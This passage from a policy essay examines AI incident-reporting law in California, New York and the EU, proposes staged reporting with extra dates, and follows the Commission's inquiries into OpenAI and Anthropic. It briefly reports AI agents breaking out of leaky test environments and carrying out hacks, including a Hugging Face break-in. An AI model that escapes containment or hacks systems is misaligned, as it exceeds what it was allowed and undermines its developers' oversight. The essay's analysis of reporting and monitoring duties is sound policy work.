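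Liability raises L, the cost of being caught. Its effect depends on whether victims can trace the harm to the model, which is difficult when the harm develops in a private conversation. It can also discourage monitoring, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use the monitoring records to show what the company knew. Fines for failing to report are also a limited deterrent. California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the law's heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The largest fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which would be more than $15 million for the same developer.

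Governments can make reporting less risky for companies. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts reports from public records requests and lets companies redact trade secrets from what legislators and the governor receive, as CalMatters (2025) reported. This confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but it also means customers may never hear about an incident. The state will publish summaries from 2027.

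Another approach is to make unreported incidents more likely to be exposed. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers, and SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. That protection is narrow because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of risk and very large harms, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. In the EU, a company that builds its product on another company's model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the provider has broken the rules, including the duty to report serious incidents.

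### The danger of too many reports

Starting every clock at the first signal would remove the incentive to delay confirmation, but it would send the authorities many false alarms. In the earlier invented example, if every surge in complaints required a report, about five out of six reports would concern a product with nothing newly wrong, and most of the rest would concern faults that did no serious harm.

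Those reports would take up officials' time, because Article 73 gives the authority that receives a report seven days to take appropriate measures. The Commission's draft guidance defends the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out information that requires no action from authorities.

Reporting in stages, as European cybersecurity law requires, is a better compromise than starting a single deadline at either suspicion or certainty. The NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. AI developers could be required to send a short early warning when staff suspect a severe harm, and a full report after they confirm it. An authority could then ignore most of the warnings until several described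 the same problem.

The reports should also include two more dates, which would be easy to add to the form: when the developer received its first signal and when it discovered the incident. California's requirements, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, cover only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's list is the same, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Without the two additional dates, officials can't calculate the detection lag or easily check whether a report met a deadline that runs from discovery.

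### The European Commission's inquiries

The break-ins of 2026 are the first serious test of these rules. The Commission was discussing the break-ins with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews.

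Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Monitoring matters for detection because a developer with well-sealed test environments can still take months to notice when one leaks.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on these incidents because they happened during tests and the AI Act exempts research. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was also unreleased. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved in the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

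Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and counts poor monitoring as part of the failure, developers would have a much clearer legal duty to find their own faults. A case limited to the leaky test environments would not clarify that duty.
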